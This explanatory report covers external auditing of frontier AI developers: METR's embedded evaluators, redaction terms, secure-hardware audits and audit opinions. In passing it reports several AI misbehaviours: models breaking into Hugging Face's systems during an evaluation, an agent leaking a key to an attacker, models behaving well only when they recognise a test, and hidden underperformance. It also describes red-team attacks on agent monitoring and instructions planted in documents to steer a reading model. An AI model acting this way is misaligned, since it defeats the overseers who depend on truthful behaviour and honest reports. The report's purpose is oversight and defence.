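| Embedded evaluator | Training and safeguards in operation, and what nobody wrote down | Much of what an employee could leak |

Documents alone can change an auditor's mind. The private version of Anthropic's August report contained examples of worrying model behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to consider the monitoring weaker than the public version had suggested. But an auditor who receives only documents can't see what the company left out of them.

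Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read certain material in an on-site reading room under a strict confidentiality agreement. They propose that an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive even for that. The auditor would then need some way to check that the summary was complete, particularly if the company supplied the system.

Model access in the pilot included the models' raw written reasoning, which companies often hide from customers. Such access shows how a model behaves in tests, but not necessarily in actual use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests the model alone may therefore misjudge the whole system.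 Solaiman added that an evaluator may need the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to reproduce a test. Weights are among the most valuable things a thief could take.

An evaluator inside the company can attack the safeguards on the systems where they run. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks doing this to some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Such findings are dangerous to reveal until the company fixes the problems, because they describe how an agent could escape notice.

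### Anthropic's terms for embedding METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with private negotiations, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with access close to an employee's.

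According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems, roughly matching what its own risk assessment team has. The six can watch how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards operate. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

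Anthropic withholds a small number of defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged communications, and the architecture of its models (their internal design). It argues that a leak of architecture information would be damaging, that evaluators also work with other companies, and that architecture usually has little bearing on risk. If it becomes relevant, staff can share it with explicit internal approval. This is a reasonable default, but architecture can be very relevant to risk. A model that did more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, would be harder to monitor, and METR would need to know enough about the change to ask about it.

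The contract also separates the six from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation and must approve publication.
- In the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in specified categories, but the evaluator can publish its opinion on whether each removal was justified.
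- In the third, which so far contains only METR, the evaluator has employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier.

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and how its safeguards work in practice, and Anthropic cannot block it. Anthropic can still demand removals in certain categories, such as passages that would reproduce confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one. METR keeps the right to state what access and information it received. As 春夏冬 observes, outsiders would depend on METR's statements to learn that Anthropic had cut something important.

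Anthropic names four conditions for evaluators of frontier models. They need expertise, including knowledge of how tests fail, such as when a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They must be independent, which Anthropic defines as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. They need enough access to assess the risk properly, and freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The arrangement is somewhat weaker than bank supervision, because Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily, while a bank can't choose its supervisor or negotiate what the supervisor may see.

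Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower terms. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of supplementary material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review, which SecureBio published in July. In October SecureBio was reviewing the corresponding section of the August report, and Anthropic said it would consider wider access once SecureBio had finished.

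Accenture will test models, assess their alignment and check safeguards, working with its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it argues that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. Accenture also has a large commercial stake in Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate.

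According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, ways governments could help embedded evaluators. The proposal is to cover who funds the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

### METR's principles and other companies' terms

METR published its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under its transparency principle, METR keeps the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. The second disclosure is more useful to someone relying on the report, because knowing that a company redacted passages, or even how many, doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on them.

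METR insists on saying how much its findings depend on hidden evidence, which goes further than Anthropic's terms. But those terms let METR argue publicly that a particular redaction was unjustified, which METR's own principle doesn't cover. A contract should include both rights, though neither limits how much a company can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment and accompanying review that METR published on 5 November, although it had announced narrower, predefined categories three weeks earlier. Anyone relying on a report should therefore check the terms stated in it instead of assuming that an announced policy applied.

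OpenAI accepted similar scrutiny after some of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research would publish the terms, scope and findings of their investigation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They covered events between 26 June and 13 July, but not a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's internal investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information. Readers could learn much about the break-in from an investigation on these terms, but little about how well OpenAI handled the aftermath.

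The pilot is the clearest evidence of what Google and Meta have agreed to. Besides model access, they gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, they had the right to redact and to leave silently. By early November, METR's list of publications included weeks-long tests inside Anthropic and OpenAI but none inside Google or Meta.

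### How an auditor protects what it learns

A company that shows an auditor its secrets also has to trust the auditor to protect them. METR has published the security measures it had in place in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself, and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that staff don't have to remember it. At the most restricted level, only researchers working directly on an evaluation know which unreleased model it concerns, what the model can do and when the evaluation takes place. Only they can send the model inputs or read its outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

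Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". This may look excessive, but METR's list of easy mistakes includes some subtle ones:

- A calendar entry can reveal a project's name on the display outside a meeting room.
- An employee who confirms that METR does not have access to one model makes it easier to guess which model it does have.
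- Someone who bets on a public prediction market about AI may give away what they know.

METR trains new staff one-to-one, with a colleague playing an inquisitive outsider who asks them sensitive questions. It also checks their backgrounds and references, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Staff may not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Even saying that no company is close to some capability could reveal what METR has seen.

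These measures helped METR obtain SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is an accountants' standard for examining how an organisation protects data. A Type I report covers whether the organisation has suitable controls on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period of months.

METR already had the certificate when it suffered two security incidents in 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for the key that METR used to access public models, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR failed to notice partly because its evaluations normally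 use enormous amounts of computing, and partly because the developer had given it the credits for free.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. They were probably after money, and perhaps access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally made a database queryable through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive model data. After a tip-off about the attack, METR took most of its public services offline. It later restored the faulty service without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher then found and reported.

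METR and its security consultants found no evidence that attackers had obtained sensitive information in either case. In March METR's internal barriers worked, because the attacker could not have reached anything sensitive through the researcher's access. The barriers failed in May when data crossed from one category into another, and METR was lucky that the attackers missed the bug. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. A company negotiating with an auditor should ask for this kind of incident history as well as a certificate.

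### Leaks to attackers and rivals

The incidents support the objection that deep access creates a security risk. An auditor that works with several AI companies holds secrets from all of them, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than any of its clients. Anthropic's terms partly address this. If the embedded team works on Anthropic's machines and the evidence stays there, a thief who breaks into METR's servers won't find it. The six evaluators are also few compared with the employees who already have access to Anthropic's secrets.

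However, a company may be able to read notes that the auditor keeps on company hardware, including the names of employees who criticised their managers, and it could cut off the auditor's access to those notes during a dispute. The contract should therefore give the auditor a private place for its notes and let it keep them if the engagement ends. The notes need strong protection, but they contain far less information than the original files.

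Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that two measures are under discussion. Company employees would observe embedded evaluators as they work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Observers might deter theft, but they would also discourage staff from speaking openly to the auditor. The ban on simultaneous work does less harm to the audit, although it would require more evaluators, and people with the right expertise are scarce. It also wouldn't stop evaluators from taking what they learned to their next job. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry, in either direction.

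Keeping METR's embedded team apart from its colleagues limits the spread of confidential information but somewhat weakens quality control. METR experts outside the team can't check its reasoning against evidence that only the team may see. An auditor with a separate team in each company would also struggle to notice that two companies had made the same mistake. Secure hardware could eventually let auditors run some checks without reading the underlying data, but evaluators still rely heavily on seeing the evidence themselves.

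Some knowledge, such as a better way to monitor agents, should reach rival companies. Cotra reports that companies have tried to share evidence privately and found it very difficult, for both social and legal reasons. An auditor can ask a company for permission to publish its safety method while keeping the commercial details secret. The auditor shouldn't pass on what it learned in confidence without permission, because companies would then stop confiding in it.

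## Checking claims with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Suppose an auditor has secret test questions and a company has a secret model. If the auditor shares the questions, the company could train the model to pass, and if the company shares the model, a thief could steal it from the auditor. A machine that neither side can open could hold both secrets, run the test and release only the score. The public would then rely on the machine for some of what it now trusts the auditor to report.

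### Commitments, sealed chips and proofs

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret file, which is called a hash commitment, and anyone who later sees the file can check that it is the same one.

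For example, a company whose staff must approve what AI agents do could publish a hash of its approval log every night. An auditor who reads the log months later can recompute the hashes and confirm that nobody has rewritten old entries, although the entries may have been false from the start. If the hashed content is easy to guess, such as a "pass" or "fail" result, the company should add a long random string to it before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash both words and see which one matches.

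A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory and runs a program the computer's owner can't read or alter. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks.

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program a distant TEE is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the exchange. The outsider sends a random number, and the TEE signs that number together with the hash of its program, using a secret key protected by the hardware:

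signature = Sign(hash of the program, random number)

If an auditor sends the number 4821 and gets back a validly signed statement containing 4821 and the hash of the approved program, the auditor knows that a genuine chip is running that program. The company can't reuse an old statement, because it would contain a different number.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

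### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a way to test a secret model with secret questions inside a TEE. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's code and questions. The audit then has six steps:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image. The chip hashes the image, and the program inside creates a public key and a private key.
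2. The TEE publishes the public key in a signed attestation. The company and the auditor both check that the hash matches the approved image and that the signature is genuine.
3. The company and the auditor each use the public key to set up their own secret key with the TEE.
4. The company encrypts and uploads its model, and the auditor encrypts and uploads the test code and questions. The TEE decrypts and hashes them.
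5. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area where malicious code in either upload can't interfere with the rest of the system. The test produces one overall result.
6. The TEE signs a statement that binds the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result, and publishes it in a public log.

The final statement might amount to "model 7f3a, test c91e, result 2.4%", where the two codes are made-up hashes identifying the model and the test. The company never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the model. Releasing a single result also limits what the auditor could steal. Dishonest test code could encode part of the model in the score, but a three-digit score can carry only about ten bits of information.

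The protocol can also link the audit to the product. If the company serves its model from a TEE, the TEE checks the model's hash against the public log before accepting any prompts. Each user then gets a signed statement linking the prompt and reply to the model and its audit result. The company would have to run its service on suitable hardware, an approach some companies are exploring for other reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for restricting sensitive data to servers shown to be trustworthy.

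Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, summarization tasks, and user messages that might provoke toxic replies. Because the TEE had little memory and no access to a graphics processor (GPU), they compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. Speeds are in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

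| | TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost about 48 times as much per token. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. The same number of ordinary cores was only about 10% faster than the TEE, so sealing the computation caused little of this delay. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on GPUs that can run a TEE, but they did not build that version.

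The compression matters more for safety claims than the cost does. The protocol includes an optional step in which a TEE compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This shows which model the compressed version came from, but not that the two behave alike. Their scores on the multiple-choice test differed by 7.5 percentage points. A company that serves the full model should therefore have the full model tested.

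By November 2026, the developers of a test had used this kind of setup to evaluate a proprietary model close to the frontier, which *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports as the first such case. Computing overhead was no longer the main obstacle. As in earlier pilots, legal agreements and code review took more effort. The largest models now have trillions of parameters and need many linked machines, and the method has not yet been extended to such clusters.

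This progress has not yet changed ordinary audits much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. Agreements are understandably slow, since the company has to be sure that the approved program can't leak its model, and the auditor has to be sure that the program runs the test properly.

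### Examining a model's internals and a company's files

A score can't show how a model arrived at its answers. An auditor may want to check the model's internal activity for signs that it is hiding an ability or still has dangerous knowledge that the company tried to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" for this. The model would run in a TEE, and the auditor would receive selected measurements of its internal activity but not its weights.

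The measurements could reveal the model's weights. Many parts of a language model multiply a list of input numbers by a fixed table of weights. If the list has 1,000 numbers, an auditor who sees the exact outputs for 1,000 suitably different inputs can work out the whole table with school algebra. The proposal therefore includes an interface that limits how much information leaves the TEE. TEE technology is ready for use, according to the proposal, but the interface is only a design and has yet to be built and tested. A pilot would need to establish whether measurements coarse enough to protect the weights are still useful to an auditor.

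Much of an auditor's evidence is in files, which software in a TEE could read without the auditor having to see them. An ordinary program could compare the access logs with the approval log and release only the percentage of agent actions that lacked approval. Other questions require reading and judgement, such as METR's question to Anthropic about whether monitoring had ever caught the model deliberately underperforming. For these, a language model in the TEE could read the monitoring records and answer yes or no.

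Duddu and He built a proof of concept for this kind of sealed reader, which Shumailov and colleagues had proposed earlier without specifying how to implement it. Even inside a TEE, the model could repeat a secret in its answer, so Duddu and He also trained it to resist attempts to extract the exact text and added a monitor that rewords answers that give away sensitive content. They tested the system on questions about a private document, comparisons between several parties' private data, and searches of a private database, but not on an audit of an AI company. They found negligible leakage, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

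In an audit, the two sides could restrict the output much more tightly by letting the machine release only "yes" or "no". Each answer would then reveal at most one bit, but a thousand answers could reveal a thousand bits, so the contract should also limit the number of questions.

The company also supplies the documents, so it could use them to manipulate the model that reads them. It could plant a sentence that instructs the model to answer "no", and if the model is public, the company could test the trick on its own copy until it worked. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers the same problem with grant applicants, who might hide instructions in white text or in a file's metadata. It proposes reducing each document to its visible text before the model reads it and recording anything suspicious. This defence does not solve the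 problem, because an instruction in the visible text could still reach the model.

A sealed reader also can't detect whether relevant files are missing. An embedded evaluator could help by tracing where the records come from and checking that the company feeds the complete set into the machine, without needing to read every record.

### Verifying a warhead without seeing its design

Arms control inspectors face a similar problem when they want to confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, but the country won't reveal how it builds them. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare each supposed warhead with one that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

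Neutrons pass through the object and hit an array of detectors behind it. More get through where there is less material, so the raw pattern would reveal the design. To prevent this, the country secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the test. If 300 neutrons would reach a detector through a genuine warhead, and the agreed total is 1,000, the country sets that detector to 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspector sees a flat image. If the country has removed some material and 400 neutrons get through, that detector reads 1,100.

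The country could try to hide this by setting the detector to 600. The inspector guards against it by choosing at random which set of detectors goes behind the accepted warhead and which behind the new object. Half the time, the false set is behind the accepted warhead and reads 900. The country's chance of cheating successfully is 50% in one round and about 3% after five rounds with fresh detectors. Real neutron counts also vary randomly, so the country adds matching random variation to the starting counts to keep the remaining noise from revealing anything.

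Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. The method can show that two objects match, but it relies on the first one being genuine. The inspector might get a genuine one by picking a deployed missile at random. Similarly, a proof about the model a company has committed to is useful to an AI auditor only if the company committed to the right one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for language models

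With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a committed model produced a particular reply without relying on a trusted chip. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. With FlashProve, a company commits to a model's weights once and can then attach a proof to each reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

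Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Much of the work in running a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. If a company claims that A × B = C for three such tables, an auditor can choose a random column of numbers *r* and check whether A × (B × *r*) equals C × *r*. This is far quicker than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C almost never passes if the auditor chooses the numbers in *r* from a large enough range. Modern proof systems apply random checks to the whole calculation and use cryptography to hide the secret parts.

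The calculation must first have exactly one right answer. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the hardware or the number of requests the computer handles at once. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable, a rival system built for models that anyone can download, does the same (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026).

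Proof systems also do their arithmetic in a limited range that wraps around, so different numbers can look the same, as 14:00 and 2:00 do on a 12-hour clock. Someone could cheat by replacing one number with another that looks the same. Sable limits every quantity so that none can wrap.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives most of the performance figures for FlashProve below, and Solberg describes what each system checks:

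| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens, and up to 16,384 |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
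| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

The two systems ran on different GPUs and measured their overhead against different baselines, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Proofs have still become much faster. The only earlier proof of the same Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds. It also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model, but that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

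Generating proofs for 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 26 hours on one GPU, and storing them would take 188 GB. Checking them all would take about 58 hours on a single processor thread, or about two and a half hours if 24 threads each checked separate proofs at that speed. An auditor could avoid most of this work by having the company commit to every reply and then asking for proofs of a random sample, which could be as small as the 59 records in the agent approval example.

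Several of FlashProve's limits matter for safety tests. Its 1,024-token window is far too short for a model that works on a task for hours. By default, the proof shows only that one token was the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a complete, shorter one.

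Sable avoids the last two problems, but its proofs reveal some information about the model. Solberg estimates that a model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable is of little use to a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

The whole-number versions also don't behave exactly like the ordinary models. FlashProve's top choice differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and Sable's differs at 13.7%. A proof about the whole-number version therefore doesn't establish anything for certain about a service that runs the ordinary one.

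*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove this mismatch by proving replies from models as companies normally serve them, including the random choices made in generating each reply. The system allows for rounding in each operation and can check an 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds. It rejected no honest calculation among millions of samples from five models. That result doesn't show how much a dishonest company could change while staying within the permitted rounding, which an auditor would also need to know.

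### Weak tests, swapped models and faulty chips

Secure hardware can prove that a test ran even if the test is poor. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a TEE to prove that a safety filter had checked an AI agent's replies. Their system detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter, the signed statement or the reply, and it slowed the agent by 34% on average. However, Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A user could therefore receive a harmful reply along with valid proof that the filter had checked it.

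The filter's code also had to be public so that users could recognise its hash, which lets a dishonest developer look for ways around the filter. Attestable Audits avoids this by keeping the questions secret, but then the public must take the auditor's and regulator's word that the questions are good. Sealing the test also doesn't stop a model from behaving well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

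The company may use a different model from the one it submitted. Outside evaluators normally can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, as Pogorelec points out. Proofs attached to the replies customers receive could confirm this for the public service, but they can't reveal a model that the company runs internally without proofs. A proof that covers only the weights and the text also wouldn't show whether the company had added a tool or removed a filter.

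To find hidden models, an auditor would have to monitor the computers themselves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that record traffic between the computers. The company would commit to its records, and the auditor would pick some at random and recompute them on machines with no outside connection. The paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature enough to become the better choice. Brundage and colleagues' highest AI Assurance Level would also require hardware checks.

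Everyone who relies on a TEE must trust its manufacturer and hope that nobody has broken its security. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known kinds of attack, including some that infer secrets from side effects of a computation. They suggest running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers. If relying parties insist on matching results from three kinds of chip, someone would have to compromise all three to fake a result, but could still steal the model by breaking into any one of them.

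Outsiders may also struggle to confirm what the approved software does. *Double Blind Evals* used Confidential Space, a Google system with public source code and published reference hashes. Outsiders can't reproduce those hashes by compiling the code, because Google's build process includes private signing keys, so they have to trust that Google built the software from the code it published.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip but still depend on correct software. FlashProve uses the proof checker Lean to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements, apart from a negligible chance of error, and that it hides the weights. Its fast verifier gave the same result as a slow reference verifier written in Lean on every test proof. But FlashProve doesn't guarantee that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, so an auditor should have a specialist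 compare the three before relying on it.

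## Writing and reading an opinion when evidence is withheld

Most relying parties see only the opinion an auditor signs. To use it well, they need to know whom the company withheld evidence from. If the auditor saw the evidence but the public didn't, the auditor can still give a full opinion, and readers have to trust its judgement. If the company also withheld the evidence from the auditor, the auditor must disclose the resulting gap in its knowledge in the opinion.

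### The four standard opinions

Accountants choose among four forms of opinion. An auditor gives a clean opinion if it has enough evidence and finds no material error. Otherwise, the form depends on what went wrong and whether the problem is pervasive, meaning it affects so much of the claim that the rest is of little use.

| Problem | Confined to part of the claim | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
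| The auditor couldn't get evidence that might have revealed one | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose an AI company claims that fewer than 5% of its agents' actions on security-critical systems ran without an employee's approval between July and September 2026. The auditor might reach any of the four opinions:

- **Clean:** The auditor compares complete access logs with the approvals and finds that 1% of actions lacked one. It concludes that the claim is fairly stated.
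- **Qualified:** The auditor finds the same 1%, but the company refuses to show it the logs of one system, which handled 10% of the actions. It concludes that the claim is fairly stated "except for" whatever those logs might have revealed.
- **Adverse:** The auditor finds that 14% of actions, spread across most of the systems, lacked approval. It concludes that the claim is not fairly stated.
- **Disclaimer:** The company has deleted the access logs for August and September. The auditor gives no opinion and explains why.

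The auditor can sometimes calculate whether a gap matters by assuming the worst about what it didn't see. If 1% of the visible actions lacked approval, and the missing logs cover a share *s* of all actions, the overall rate can't be higher than:

0.01 × (1 − *s*) + *s*

This stays below 5% if *s* is under about 4%, so an auditor could still give a clean opinion when the gap is that small. If the missing logs cover 10% of actions, the rate could be as high as 10.9%, and the auditor should qualify its opinion. If they cover 60%, a disclaimer is more honest. The auditor should get the size of the gap from an independent source, such as the cloud provider, because a company that hides logs may also understate how many actions they cover.

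A disclaimer also avoids a dilemma that Buck Shlegeris describes. If an assessor makes its best guess about a company that refuses access, companies with bad practices gain by hiding them. If the assessor gives such a company a bad score instead, the company can tell people that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it, and some staff at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. An auditor that gives a disclaimer records the refusal without guessing. This discourages secrecy only if customers, insurers and regulators treat a disclaimer as bad news.

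The four forms don't work as well for scientific claims, which can be true even if the company argues for them badly. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey about how staff used the model. METR was rejecting the argument but not necessarily the conclusion, so this was not an adverse opinion.

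In its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, METR gives each claim separate grades for the reasoning, the information provided and whether METR agrees. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR found significant issues with the reasoning behind the main conclusion but still agreed with it. METR explained that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Separate grades are more informative than a single verdict, but an auditor that agrees with a poorly argued claim should explain why, as METR did.

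### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also suggest checking whether published assessments disclose who the evaluator was, what limits it had on access and what constraints it had on publication. For the claim about agent approvals, with invented details, the core of a report might read:

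> We examined the company's claim that, between 1 July and 30 September 2026, fewer than 5% of its AI agents' actions on security-critical systems lacked an employee's approval. We judged the claim against version 3 of the company's published approval policy. We read the access and approval logs of 14 systems and interviewed nine employees. The company, citing a customer contract, refused us the logs of a fifteenth system, which according to the cloud provider handled 10% of the actions. In our opinion, except for the possible effect of the logs we did not see, the claim is fairly stated in all material respects. This is a reasonable assurance opinion. The company removed two passages from our report. We have marked both removals, and neither affects our opinion. We signed this opinion on 20 November 2026. Nobody should use it as evidence of current practice after 31 March 2027, or after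 the company changes its approval software or gives agents access to another security-critical system.

The auditor repeats the claim in full because the company will probably want to quote the verdict alone. "Auditor confirms that our agents are under control" would be a much broader claim than the one the auditor examined.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explain every exclusion, for example by saying that they lacked the resources, that the topic didn't apply or that the company denied access. A reader should draw different conclusions from each reason. An auditor that ran out of time might have found no problems even if it had had another month, but a company that denied access may have had something to hide. Auditors should also record the company's objections and how they dealt with them.

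Auditors also withhold information. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations should protect the evaluator's privacy as well as the model owner's. An auditor may keep its test questions secret but should disclose that it is doing so. Brundage and colleagues want another auditor with the same access to be able to reproduce an audit's key steps, except for techniques unique to the original auditor.

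An opinion about a past quarter doesn't become false when the company changes its software. But readers usually care about what the company is doing now, so the auditor should specify when the opinion stops being useful evidence of current practice. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the assumptions that determined whether its assessment would apply to later models. METR wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since a model with bad intentions might find weaker safeguards there. Anyone can watch for this kind of change without seeing confidential evidence.

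Readers also need a way to know when an opinion has lapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could eventually run a public tracker listing each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Without one, the auditor could post the opinion's current status on its own website, since a company has little reason to announce that a favourable opinion has expired.

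### Four tests for redactions

In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. In October METR published its answers to four tests:

| Test | What it asks | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Relatively small passages on data filtering, training, differences between model generations and the status of internal research |
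| Justification | Does the auditor agree with the company's published reasons? | Yes, the cuts protected against misuse or kept commercially sensitive information private |
| Balance | Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | Yes, publishing the material would have had little benefit or done harm |
| Materiality | Do any cuts bear on the auditor's disagreements with the report? | Only some details about how the models differed were material to METR's assessment |

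The last test led to a change in the report. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and between Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. METR agreed that the estimate should stay confidential but could not directly verify it. Readers therefore learned that part of the argument depended on a number they could not see, and that METR had taken that number partly on trust.

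METR's materiality test, as worded, is narrower than the accountants' test because it covers only cuts that bear on METR's disagreements. A hidden fact might be the whole reason an auditor agrees with a claim, and a relying party who saw it might not be convinced. An auditor should therefore ask whether reading the removed passage could change a relying party's decision. In October METR went beyond its wording and also identified hidden information that supported its agreement.

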